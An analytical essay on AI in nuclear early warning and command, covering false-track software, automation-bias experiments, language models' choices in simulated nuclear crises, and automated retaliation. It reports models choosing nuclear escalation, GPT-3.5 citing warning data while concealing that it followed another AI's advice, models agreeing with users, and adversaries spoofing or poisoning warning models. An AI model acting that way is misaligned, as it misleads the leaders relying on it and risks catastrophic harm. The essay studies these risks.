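When a model merges sensor data with intelligence reports, an officer can end up counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance of attack partly because it has processed reports of rising tension, and an officer who knows about the same tension then raises the estimate to 80 per cent because of it. To avoid this, the display would have to show how much of the model's estimate came from the sensors alone.

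New weapons may weaken independent confirmation whether or not a government uses AI. Ground radars detect hypersonic missiles late because they fly lower than ballistic missiles. Hruby and Miller suggest that a future system might confirm an attack with two types of satellite sensor instead of a satellite and a radar. That would save time, but if the sensors shared a satellite or ground processing software, a single fault could affect both.

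### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

The best-documented American project is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the defence company Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force's infrared warning satellites. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, said that its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one (Sodders, 2023, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*). The software examines dozens of features of each track, such as speed and altitude, to judge whether it is real. In a trial on more than 100,000 past tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones and discarded no real events.

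At that rate, operators would have about 1,300 events a month to examine instead of 6,500, or roughly two an hour instead of nine. The extra time for each event is a benefit for a total budget of $5.4 million, when a new satellite network costs billions. But a false track is much less serious than a false alarm of nuclear attack. Operators dismiss nearly all of these tracks as routine, so removing 80 per cent of them does not remove 80 per cent of the risk that a false warning reaches a president.

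The software discarded no real events, but this result is harder to interpret because the published summary does not give the number of real events in the trial. If they were as rare as in daily operations, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83. With no misses in 83 events, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The developers may well have included many more real launches, and with 3,000 the figure would fall to 0.1 per cent. Random misses at either rate would not hide a large attack. It would be more serious if the software consistently misjudged one new type of missile and so missed every one of them.

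Published descriptions also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. The Space Force wrote of reducing the false events that operators see. But John Stengel, a Northrop director, told C4ISRNET, a defence technology news site, that the software would still show the operator a doubtful track and let them decide. Stengel's version is safer, since an operator could still identify a real missile that the software had doubted, but it saves less work.

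Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page puts the cut in false tracks at 70 per cent, which is lower than the Space Force's figure. Reim reported in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that operational use would begin in 2025, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. In September 2025 the Space Force accepted a broader update to its missile-warning software, which it said would operate "with more accuracy at a faster cadence" (U.S. Space Force, *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery*). It is unclear whether this update includes the false-track software.

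### The Defense Innovation Unit's plans

In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to build a much more ambitious system, the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It would merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a constantly updated picture of missile and space threats. Its alerts would carry confidence scores and could go to human analysts or directly into automated command systems. The invitation does not mention nuclear warning. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck 2026) presents the system mainly as a tool for missile defence, where operators have to decide quickly how to use scarce interceptors.

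DIU requires new data to appear on the display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The three-second difference could matter to an interceptor crew but would hardly affect a president with several minutes to decide. DIU sets no exact targets for false alarms or missed attacks. It does require transparent reasoning and a record of where each piece of data came from, which would help an officer check whether two reports share a source. It also favours bidders who can show large gains in speed and accuracy over "existing baseline systems", but does not ask for a comparison with extra sensors.

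The United States is also adding sensors, so the Pentagon could in principle compare the two approaches. In December 2025 it accepted a new missile-warning radar in Alaska. The U.S. Space Force notice *Combat Forces Command Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) operational acceptance* says the radar can track several long-range threats at once and distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones. But GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) urged the agency building a new satellite network to be more realistic and open about delivery risks. Stengel points out that more sensitive sensors also produce more false tracks, which is a fair argument for buying better software along with them.

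The United States appears not to have published a rate of false alarms or missed attacks for its whole warning system, with or without AI. The secrecy is partly justified, because an enemy who knew the miss rate for a particular missile could exploit it. But it leaves outsiders with little more than the 70 and 80 per cent figures for false tracks, and neither measures how often a false warning would get past a second sensor.

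### Training for an attack that has never happened

Scharre's point that no data exist for a nuclear war also applies to warning software, but its developers do have data from missile tests and conventional wars. For newer or rarely tested missiles, they can add synthetic data, which computers generate from physical models of how a rocket burns and flies. Hruby and Miller consider synthetic data necessary but no substitute for large amounts of real data. Synthetic data also contain their makers' assumptions. If engineers expect an attack over the Arctic, for instance, the software may perform worse on one from the south.

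The shortage matters less for identifying missiles than for judging whether several missiles amount to a nuclear attack. A rocket engine gives off the same heat in a test as in a war, so defenders of machine learning can convincingly argue that past launches are good training data for a filter that picks out missiles. Stengel says that developers will retrain Northrop's software as other countries change their weapons. But there are no real examples for training software to judge whether a group of missiles is a nuclear attack.

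An adversary can also deceive the software by altering its input (spoofing) or corrupting its training data. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that a spoofed model can be wrong with high confidence. They wrote that training the model on examples of spoofing reduced the problem somewhat, but that there was no known solution.

A state planning a first strike would want to hide its missiles, and a third party might want to fake an attack by someone else. Hruby and Miller mention both possibilities. Faking an attack would be hard against independent sensors, because the attacker would have to produce a convincing heat signal and a matching radar track at the same time. Breaking into a single model that merges the heat and radar data might be easier.

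Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and expect that good designs could also make accidents less likely in nuclear weapons operations. Most of that safety record comes from rule-based systems in predictable conditions. Hruby and Miller think that well-trained AI could distinguish missiles from background noise better and faster than people. But they say that developers would have to keep testing it after deployment, and that suitable test methods did not yet exist in 2021.

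### Telling other states about launches

Some false alarms start with a real rocket that operators mistake for an attack. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket off the coast of Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Moscow about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike.

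Governments try to prevent such mistakes by announcing launches in advance. Under a 1988 agreement, Washington and Moscow give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, including the date, launch area and impact area. When Russia suspended its participation in the New START arms treaty in 2023, it said it would keep observing this agreement. Russia and China signed a launch notification agreement in 2009, and India and Pakistan have one for ballistic missile tests. Under the non-binding Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, more than 140 states have agreed to announce space launches as well. China is not a member, but it gave Washington some notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

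A notice changes the prior only for the launch it describes. If a rocket appears at the announced time and place and follows the announced path, it is almost certainly the test. An attacker could announce a test as cover, but a large attack would not match the notice. Notification would not have prevented the alarms of 1979, 1980 or 1983, because none of them involved a rocket.

Sharing live warning data could help with those cases too. American and Russian officers tried it around New Year 2000, watching American warning data together in Colorado in case the date change caused computer faults. Later that year, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. The centre never opened, at first because of disputes over taxes and legal liability and later because relations worsened.

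Shared data are less useful when the suspected attacker supplies them. In 1983, American satellite data showing that no missiles had left their silos would have been weak evidence for Petrov, because a government that had attacked would have tried to show the same thing. A feed that had correctly reported every American test for years would deserve more trust, although its owner could still alter it on the day of an attack. The data would be most useful for launches by third countries, which neither Washington nor Moscow would have much reason to conceal.

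Launch notification is cheap compared with new satellites, but a notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens. In 1995, an ordinary database that compared new tracks with announced launches could have given Russian radar crews Norway's launch notice.

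## Human judgement beside a machine's advice

Better sensors and software improve the information an officer sees, but someone still has to decide whether to believe it. More accurate advice may not lead to better decisions if people accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right, though proponents of AI in nuclear command mostly assume that it will.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite is undue distrust, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame both faulty automatic identification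 and an organisation used to relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

The benefit of a machine's advice depends heavily on how the user responds to it. In an invented example, an officer classifies 1,000 events as threatening or harmless and gets 100 wrong. Software gets 50 wrong, including 10 that the officer also gets wrong. Its advice could therefore correct 90 of the officer's errors, but it could also lead the officer to abandon 40 correct answers.

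| How the officer treats conflicting advice | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all of it | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Follows all of it | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Follows 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong | 72 | 8 | 36 |
| Follows 30% of the right advice and 75% of the wrong | 27 | 30 | 103 |

An officer who can tell good advice from bad does better with the software than either would alone, but one who can't may do slightly worse than with no software, even though the software makes half as many errors as the officer. Error totals also count every error equally, while in nuclear command, one false report of an attack that a leader believes could outweigh dozens of corrected mistakes about troop movements.

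### Experiments on military tasks

Horowitz and Kahn designed and ran a test of this kind in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to look at a partly hidden picture of an aircraft and judge from its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The person then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

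People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that reliance on AI rises with a little knowledge and then falls as people learn more. But the figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure reliance rather than error.

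Cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared the 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and university-educated. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of switching to its answer, compared with 18 per cent for civilians. This encouraging difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. It doesn't prove that military training caused the difference, because people who choose West Point differ from other students in many ways. The civilians also got only 52 per cent right in practice, so they had good reason to doubt their own answers.

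The study's figure for undue distrust is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But their analysis covers 516 trials for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which a cadet received any AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, leaving nothing to reject. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate participants' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers.

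Cadets treated AI and human analysts much alike, but they switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Giving weight to testing is sensible if the tests resemble the situation at hand, but for nuclear warning they may not. Reliability creates a related problem, because users get very little practice in catching errors when software is wrong only once in ten years. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

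Stronger evidence of distrust comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, participants distrusted the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike risked killing many civilians. Explanations reduced the distrust and made participants consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. If higher stakes make officers more sceptical, a president might be less likely than a junior operator to defer to a machine. However, participants in an experiment know they are being watched and are not in danger, so they may behave differently in a real conflict.

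Two further studies show why attitudes are a poor guide to decisions. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left people some control and came under international oversight, but none of them had to act on a system's advice. In a study outside the military, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants had to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. They liked the AI adviser better than the human one, but neither adviser changed how they divided the money.

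Distrust can also slow decisions. In a Taiwan crisis war game that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. Such scrutiny is desirable in a crisis lasting days, but during a missile's flight it would take up some of the minutes that AI was supposed to save a president.

### A simulated nuclear crisis with and without AI advice

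Very few public experiments have put people through a simulated nuclear crisis both with and without AI advice. The clearest example is Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, an undergraduate thesis from the time of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Tao gave 113 people five simulated crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

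One group had no AI. A second group received assessments that Tao had written but that appeared to come from a specialised AI, and these were sensible in all four practice rounds. A third group had the same supposed AI but saw it make an obvious mistake in one practice round. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI's assessment put the chance of attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

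| Group | Launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI that had already failed once | 9.1% |

These differences are large but come from a small sample. The percentages fit 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, as Tao points out, so people might have followed an equally confident general just as readily. Because the AI was wrong in the only crisis that counted, the experiment measured the harm from bad advice but not the benefit of good advice.

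Real users may rely on such software more or less than Tao's participants did. A president would probably take more care than a survey volunteer. But Tao's volunteers could read all 25 indicators themselves, while real software might combine thousands that no one could check in time. Officers might also have trusted the software for years, and they would lack the feedback Tao provided after each practice crisis.

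People without AI aren't a perfect standard either. Nearly 9 per cent of Tao's unaided group started a nuclear war on evidence that suggested little danger. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which ordinary habits of thought, such as judging by feeling and becoming numb to deaths as the numbers grew, increased support for nuclear strikes. Advocates of AI can fairly say that software might correct some of this, but it would have to do so without adding more errors of its own, and results from the models tested so far are mixed.

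### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Several teams have had large language models make nuclear decisions in simulations. The most detailed is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a series of 21 crisis games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Eight were concessions, which no model ever chose. Both sides moved at once, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

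Claude reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* gives 95 per cent, presumably because it counts a game if either side used tactical nuclear weapons. All-out war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme actions to that level.

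GPT-5.2, the model that changed most between games, reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games also differed in other ways that may have contributed. The account by skyresearch incorrectly treats the deadline as the only difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the data company Scale AI, tested models with single questions instead of games. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In those 76, a model advising a nuclear-armed state could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, with the options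 in random order.

The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all these recommendations were for threats, and no model recommended an attack in 2 per cent or more of its answers. Models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Real differences between the two countries' doctrines could explain some of this gap.

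Repeating the question often changed the answer. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An aide who asked once could therefore mistake a nuclear threat for the software's consistent answer when a second try would have produced something milder. Asking many times and showing the spread would help, but it would not show which answer was right. Gemini, the most consistent model on these questions, also recommended nuclear attack most often.

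Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested whether the language of a prompt affects a model's advice on nuclear use. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a board game against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. A launch guaranteed victory, retaliation was impossible, and the instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When its side was far ahead, the figures were 40 per cent and zero. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was far ahead, but five models launched in most runs whatever the language.

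The language in which the model reasoned seems to have mattered more than the language of the question. In the comfortable-win version, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told Claude to do all its thinking in Japanese, and launches fell from 93 to 37 per cent of runs. The 93 per cent came from runs in which Touchent had told Claude to think in English. Without that instruction, Claude launched in only 40 per cent of runs, although it was presumably already thinking in English.

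GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, with very different results:

| Setting | What counts as nuclear use | How often GPT-5.2 did it |
|---|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Reaching tactical use or beyond at any point | 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | The same | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions | Recommending a nuclear attack | Under 2% of answers |
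| Touchent's board game | Launching at a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs, depending on scenario and language |

Part of the gap arises because a long game offers more chances to use a weapon than a single question does. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. If turns were independent, a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon in about 28 per cent of such games. That is still well below GPT-5.2's overall rate of 64 per cent, so the scenario, the rules and the rewards for winning must also matter. Calling a model hawkish or restrained makes little sense without saying what the user asked it to do.

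### Making the models less aggressive

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) treats this sensitivity as an opportunity. Elbaum and Panter simplified an earlier war game in which one model plays eight imaginary countries that interact for 14 days. Each hostile act raises an escalation score. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain.

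Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its output is, cut the average score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57 per cent, and no country then used nuclear weapons. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation had little effect. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

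Elbaum and Panter's results show that aggression in these games isn't a fixed property of the technology. But they scored only escalation and did not assess whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that always recommended doing nothing would have scored very well. The results also mean that whoever writes the model's instructions can make its advice more hawkish as easily as more cautious, and a leader reading the advice may never see those instructions.

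### From a model's choices to a leader's decisions

All these simulations test models acting alone, which no government proposes for nuclear weapons. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne said in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). Payne is concerned that such models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

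A government needs to know whether leaders decide better with a model's advice than without it. The simulations leave out the leaders, so the model's own choices are only indirect evidence. An aggressive model might do little harm if its users asked it only to summarise reports, or if its recommendations were so extreme that everyone ignored them, while false confidence about how a rival would respond might lead a president into serious harm even if the model that gave it was cautious. Jensen and colleagues call for studies of people and models working together, and for tests of the complete systems that officials would use, since instructions, documents and tools can all change a model's behaviour.

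Comparisons with human experts are also scarce. In the best-known one, from 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same war game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed with the details of the scenario. According to Payne, the models also failed to reflect how differences between the people involved would affect their decisions. The results are out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because developers have replaced those models several times. The method is still useful, and neither Payne's simulation nor the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues has a human group playing the same scenarios.

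Tao's thesis also suggests that software might defer to other software. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced the human participants, neither model launched in the last crisis without the AI's advice. With the advice, GPT-3.5 launched in 90 per cent of runs and GPT-4 in 40 per cent. In about half of its launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and cited the warning data instead. The models are old and had only ten runs each, but the pattern would matter in a command system where one program summarises another's output. An officer might see two assessments that agree and not realise that one was copied from the other.

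### The Soviet model and the strike on Minab

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer to help judge the danger of a surprise nuclear attack. A 1990 review for the US president, declassified in 2015, described a KGB model that combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a single score for Soviet strength, with American strength set at 100. Soviet leaders reportedly considered a score of 60 enough for safety. By 1984 it had fallen to about 45.

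The KGB had also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack, such as lights burning late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that his colleagues reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe them. Any calculation that relied on such reports would have counted the KGB's own fears as independent evidence.

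The Soviet model was not AI in the modern sense, since people had set its weights. The evidence comes from a few intelligence sources, and historians disagree about how much Soviet leaders feared an attack, so it would be wrong to say that the model nearly caused a war. Better software might not fix the fault this case illustrates, because a modern system would also produce a misleading figure if its human sources left out their doubts. A simple instruction to report contrary signs as well might have helped more than a better model.

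The more recent case is still in dispute. During the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which applies AI to images and other data to help identify targets. One American strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November 2026 (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*) that accounts citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

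Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

None of this establishes automation bias, because a staff without AI could have made the same mistake if the target list was years out of date. To judge how far AI was to blame, investigators would need to know what the software displayed, who checked it, how long they had and what happened to the warnings. The case does show how hard it can be to reconstruct AI's part in a decision afterwards, even with a person formally in charge.

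### Improving judgement without AI

Governments can also try to improve leaders' judgement directly, most cheaply through training. In a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded from 2011 to 2015, Philip Tetlock and other psychologists found that about an hour's training in probability made volunteers' forecasts of world events 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. The gain is modest, but it came from a controlled comparison over four years, and no one has yet produced evidence that strong for AI advice in nuclear command. However, the volunteers had days or weeks to think, and a president may be unwilling to do even an hour of training.

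Training can also make AI advice safer. In Tao's experiment, seeing the AI fail once brought launches back to the level of the group without AI. Commanders could build such failures into exercises at little cost. They would need to vary the failures, since officers who have practised spotting one kind of mistake may miss another. They would also need to limit the number, since too many failures could teach officers to ignore good advice.

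Taking part in exercises can change how leaders think about nuclear war, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 1983 the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff secretly played their own roles in a war game called Proud Prophet. They followed the actual war plans, and limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange. The strategist Paul Bracken, who took part, later wrote that the experience led officials to drop several ideas about limited nuclear war. Nobody can say what they would have decided without the game, but it gave them experience of making the choices themselves, which a briefing or a software forecast cannot.

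Advisers who disagree are another safeguard. In October 1962 President Kennedy leaned towards bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but chose a naval blockade after several days of argument among his advisers. In experiments, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a person who really disagrees prompts a group to think more widely than someone playing devil's advocate does. So a president would probably gain more from appointing advisers with different views than from giving one of them the job of objecting.

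A language model could write the case against an attack in seconds, but it would be more like a devil's advocate than someone who really disagrees. If the same model had also written the case for the attack, both might contain the same factual mistake. Language models also tend to agree with their users, which is a problem when advising someone who has nearly decided. Human dissent takes time, so if leaders would have only a few minutes to decide, they would need to hold the argument in advance.

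Clearer displays of uncertainty take almost no extra time. The psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to decide each night whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they kept more trust in the forecasts after errors. A warning display could similarly show the probability that a track is a missile, which sensors support that reading and which have detected nothing. The experiment relied on forecasts that meteorologists can check every morning. Forecasts of a rival's nuclear attack have no comparable record of accuracy, so displaying "67 per cent" would suggest a precision that no one could justify. It would be more honest to show a range, with the reasons for it and the main evidence against it.

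## Secure retaliation and the reactions of rivals

A leader with sound advice may still feel pressed to fire early if waiting could mean losing the ability to retaliate. A government that is confident of its second-strike capability is freer to doubt a warning, and it is safer when its rival is equally confident of its own.

To retaliate, a state needs both surviving weapons and an order that reaches them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has an 80 per cent chance of keeping enough weapons and a 50 per cent chance of getting an order to them. If the two are independent, it has a 40 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. AI that raised the chance of getting an order through to 90 per cent would raise the overall chance to 72 per cent. But if a rival then used AI to find more of the weapons, and so halved the chance of keeping enough of them to 40 per cent, the overall chance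 would fall to 36 per cent. That is slightly lower than before either state adopted AI, even though both systems worked.

### Getting an order through

In peacetime, American orders can travel over many satellites, cables and radio links, but only a few of these may survive an attack. AI could help make good use of the surviving links. A radio that learns a jammer's pattern can switch frequency faster than an operator can, and routing software can detect a failing link and reroute the order. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, also mention using AI to search a state's own command network for vulnerabilities. This may be the safest of these uses, because engineers can check each flaw in peacetime and the software never handles a launch order. But an attacker with similar software could look for the same flaws.

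Routing software can send messages only over links that still work. Submerged submarines, for example, receive orders by very low frequency radio, which needs enormous antennas, so a state has few such transmitters on land. If an attack destroys them, the order has to go through an aircraft that trails a long wire antenna. Nuclear explosions can also disrupt radio signals, and developers have little data on this beyond a few high-altitude tests that ended in 1962. The software would also need data on which links were working, and that data would travel over the same damaged network.

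A launch order is short, so a state can send it over every link at once. If three links each have a 70 per cent chance of working and fail independently, at least one will deliver the order 97 per cent of the time. A single link that software had improved to 90 per cent would be less reliable than the three together. AI would help more if one jammer could disrupt all three links, because the copies would then fail together.

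AI might also help a state hide its forces, for instance by planning launchers' movements to avoid a rival's satellites. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz considers a more radical option, nuclear-armed bombers or submarines without crews. They could stay out for months, so a state with few weapons might find them more reliable for retaliation than crewed ones, which must return to base more often. But nobody on board could question a mistake. Horowitz thinks most governments would refuse to give up that much control. He treats Russia as a large exception because of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Vladimir Putin described in 2018.

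### Finding launchers and submarines

The same technology could make a rival's forces easier to find. Drones could watch mobile launchers continuously while software combines their images with other data. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines on their way to patrol. Task Force Ocean, an American naval research programme, set out to train software to track submarines better than people can.

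An attacker who has found a launcher still has to hit it before it moves away. If the launcher drives off at 40 kilometres an hour when the attacker fires, and the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. A warhead that destroys launchers within three kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need about 45 warheads for one launcher, or fewer if the launcher has to stay on roads. With a flight time of six minutes, two or three warheads might be enough, so using a faster missile, or firing from closer, can matter more than better tracking.

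The attacker also has to destroy almost everything at once. With a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would miss five on average and destroy all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. A small surviving force can be enough for retaliation. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

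Submarines are harder still to track. Underwater drones are small and have little power, and signals travel poorly through seawater, so a drone that detects a submarine may struggle to report it. Horowitz points out that monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrows, would require a very large number of sensors, with better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. He cautions that faster progress than experts expect would increase the danger. The algorithms may well progress that fast, though batteries and underwater communication are less likely to. He cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that software able to do mathematical research was about 45 years away, and it took less than ten.

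These are good reasons to doubt that AI will soon make a successful first strike possible, but they may not reassure the state whose forces are being tracked. That state may react to even a one-in-ten chance that an attacker can find all its forces, although the attacker would need to be nearly certain of finding them. Chinese military researchers already worry about American AI finding their missiles. Tracking software could therefore damage stability long before it gives its owner a useful advantage.

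### Confidence in retaliation and confidence in software

Horowitz uses how confident states are that they can retaliate to predict which ones will take dangerous risks with AI. He concedes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment", because states have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces. He also accepts that people can argue logically for either outcome, and he offers a theory to judge between those arguments.

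According to this theory, a government that already expects to be able to retaliate gains little from software that reacts faster than people or acts without them, so it has no good reason to accept the risk of an accident. A government that doubts its ability to retaliate gains more and may accept that risk. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as states that could be tempted. He suggests that confidence in American forces may be one reason senior US officials have sounded unenthusiastic about AI in the core of nuclear command.

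Horowitz says people often expect too much of a new technology and stop looking for its errors. After some disappointments or accidents, they may trust it too little, even though it has kept improving. He calls this a trust gap and gives the example of Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better ones were available. With enough experience, people's beliefs about a technology come to match its performance, which he calls calibration.

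In nuclear command, overconfidence in AI could lead officers to believe a false alarm, or lead a government to gamble in a crisis because it thinks its software has found the rival's launchers. During a trust gap, officers might ignore software that correctly identifies a false alarm. Together, the two halves of the theory imply that the most dangerous case is a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate and adopts AI while still overrating the technology. Horowitz also expects autocrats to accept more risk, since they distrust their own soldiers and may like a system that cannot disobey.

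Some evidence fits this theory poorly. In 2026, Correll called AI integral to US Strategic Command's mission, even though the United States has one of the most secure second-strike capabilities in the world. He was talking about data analysis, though, not launching weapons. Nuclear forces would also probably never reach calibration, because nobody can watch software perform in a nuclear war and then adjust their trust in it, as an army can with its rifles after each battle. Developers also replace AI models so often that experience with one may not apply to the next. Horowitz calls his curve notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, skipped the period of hype.

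If he is right about incentives, a state that uses AI to track a rival's launchers gives that rival a reason to automate its retaliation. Washington would then be undermining the human control it asks Beijing to promise.

### What Perimeter did

Automated retaliation is the extreme case of using machines to secure a second strike. The best-known example is the Soviet Perimeter system, which used no AI in the modern sense. Accounts differ on how automatic it was.

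*Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) describes Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with American officials who confirmed key details. In this account, the General Staff would activate Perimeter in a crisis by sending a radio station part of the codes that unlock the missiles. If equipment at the station then detected nearby nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the General Staff, it sent a launch order to special rockets, which would fly over the missile fields for half an hour and transmit the order directly to the nuclear missiles. A small team had to carry out some mechanical steps at the station, but the rest was automatic and the missiles needed no crews. On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a test in which one of these rockets relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then launched.

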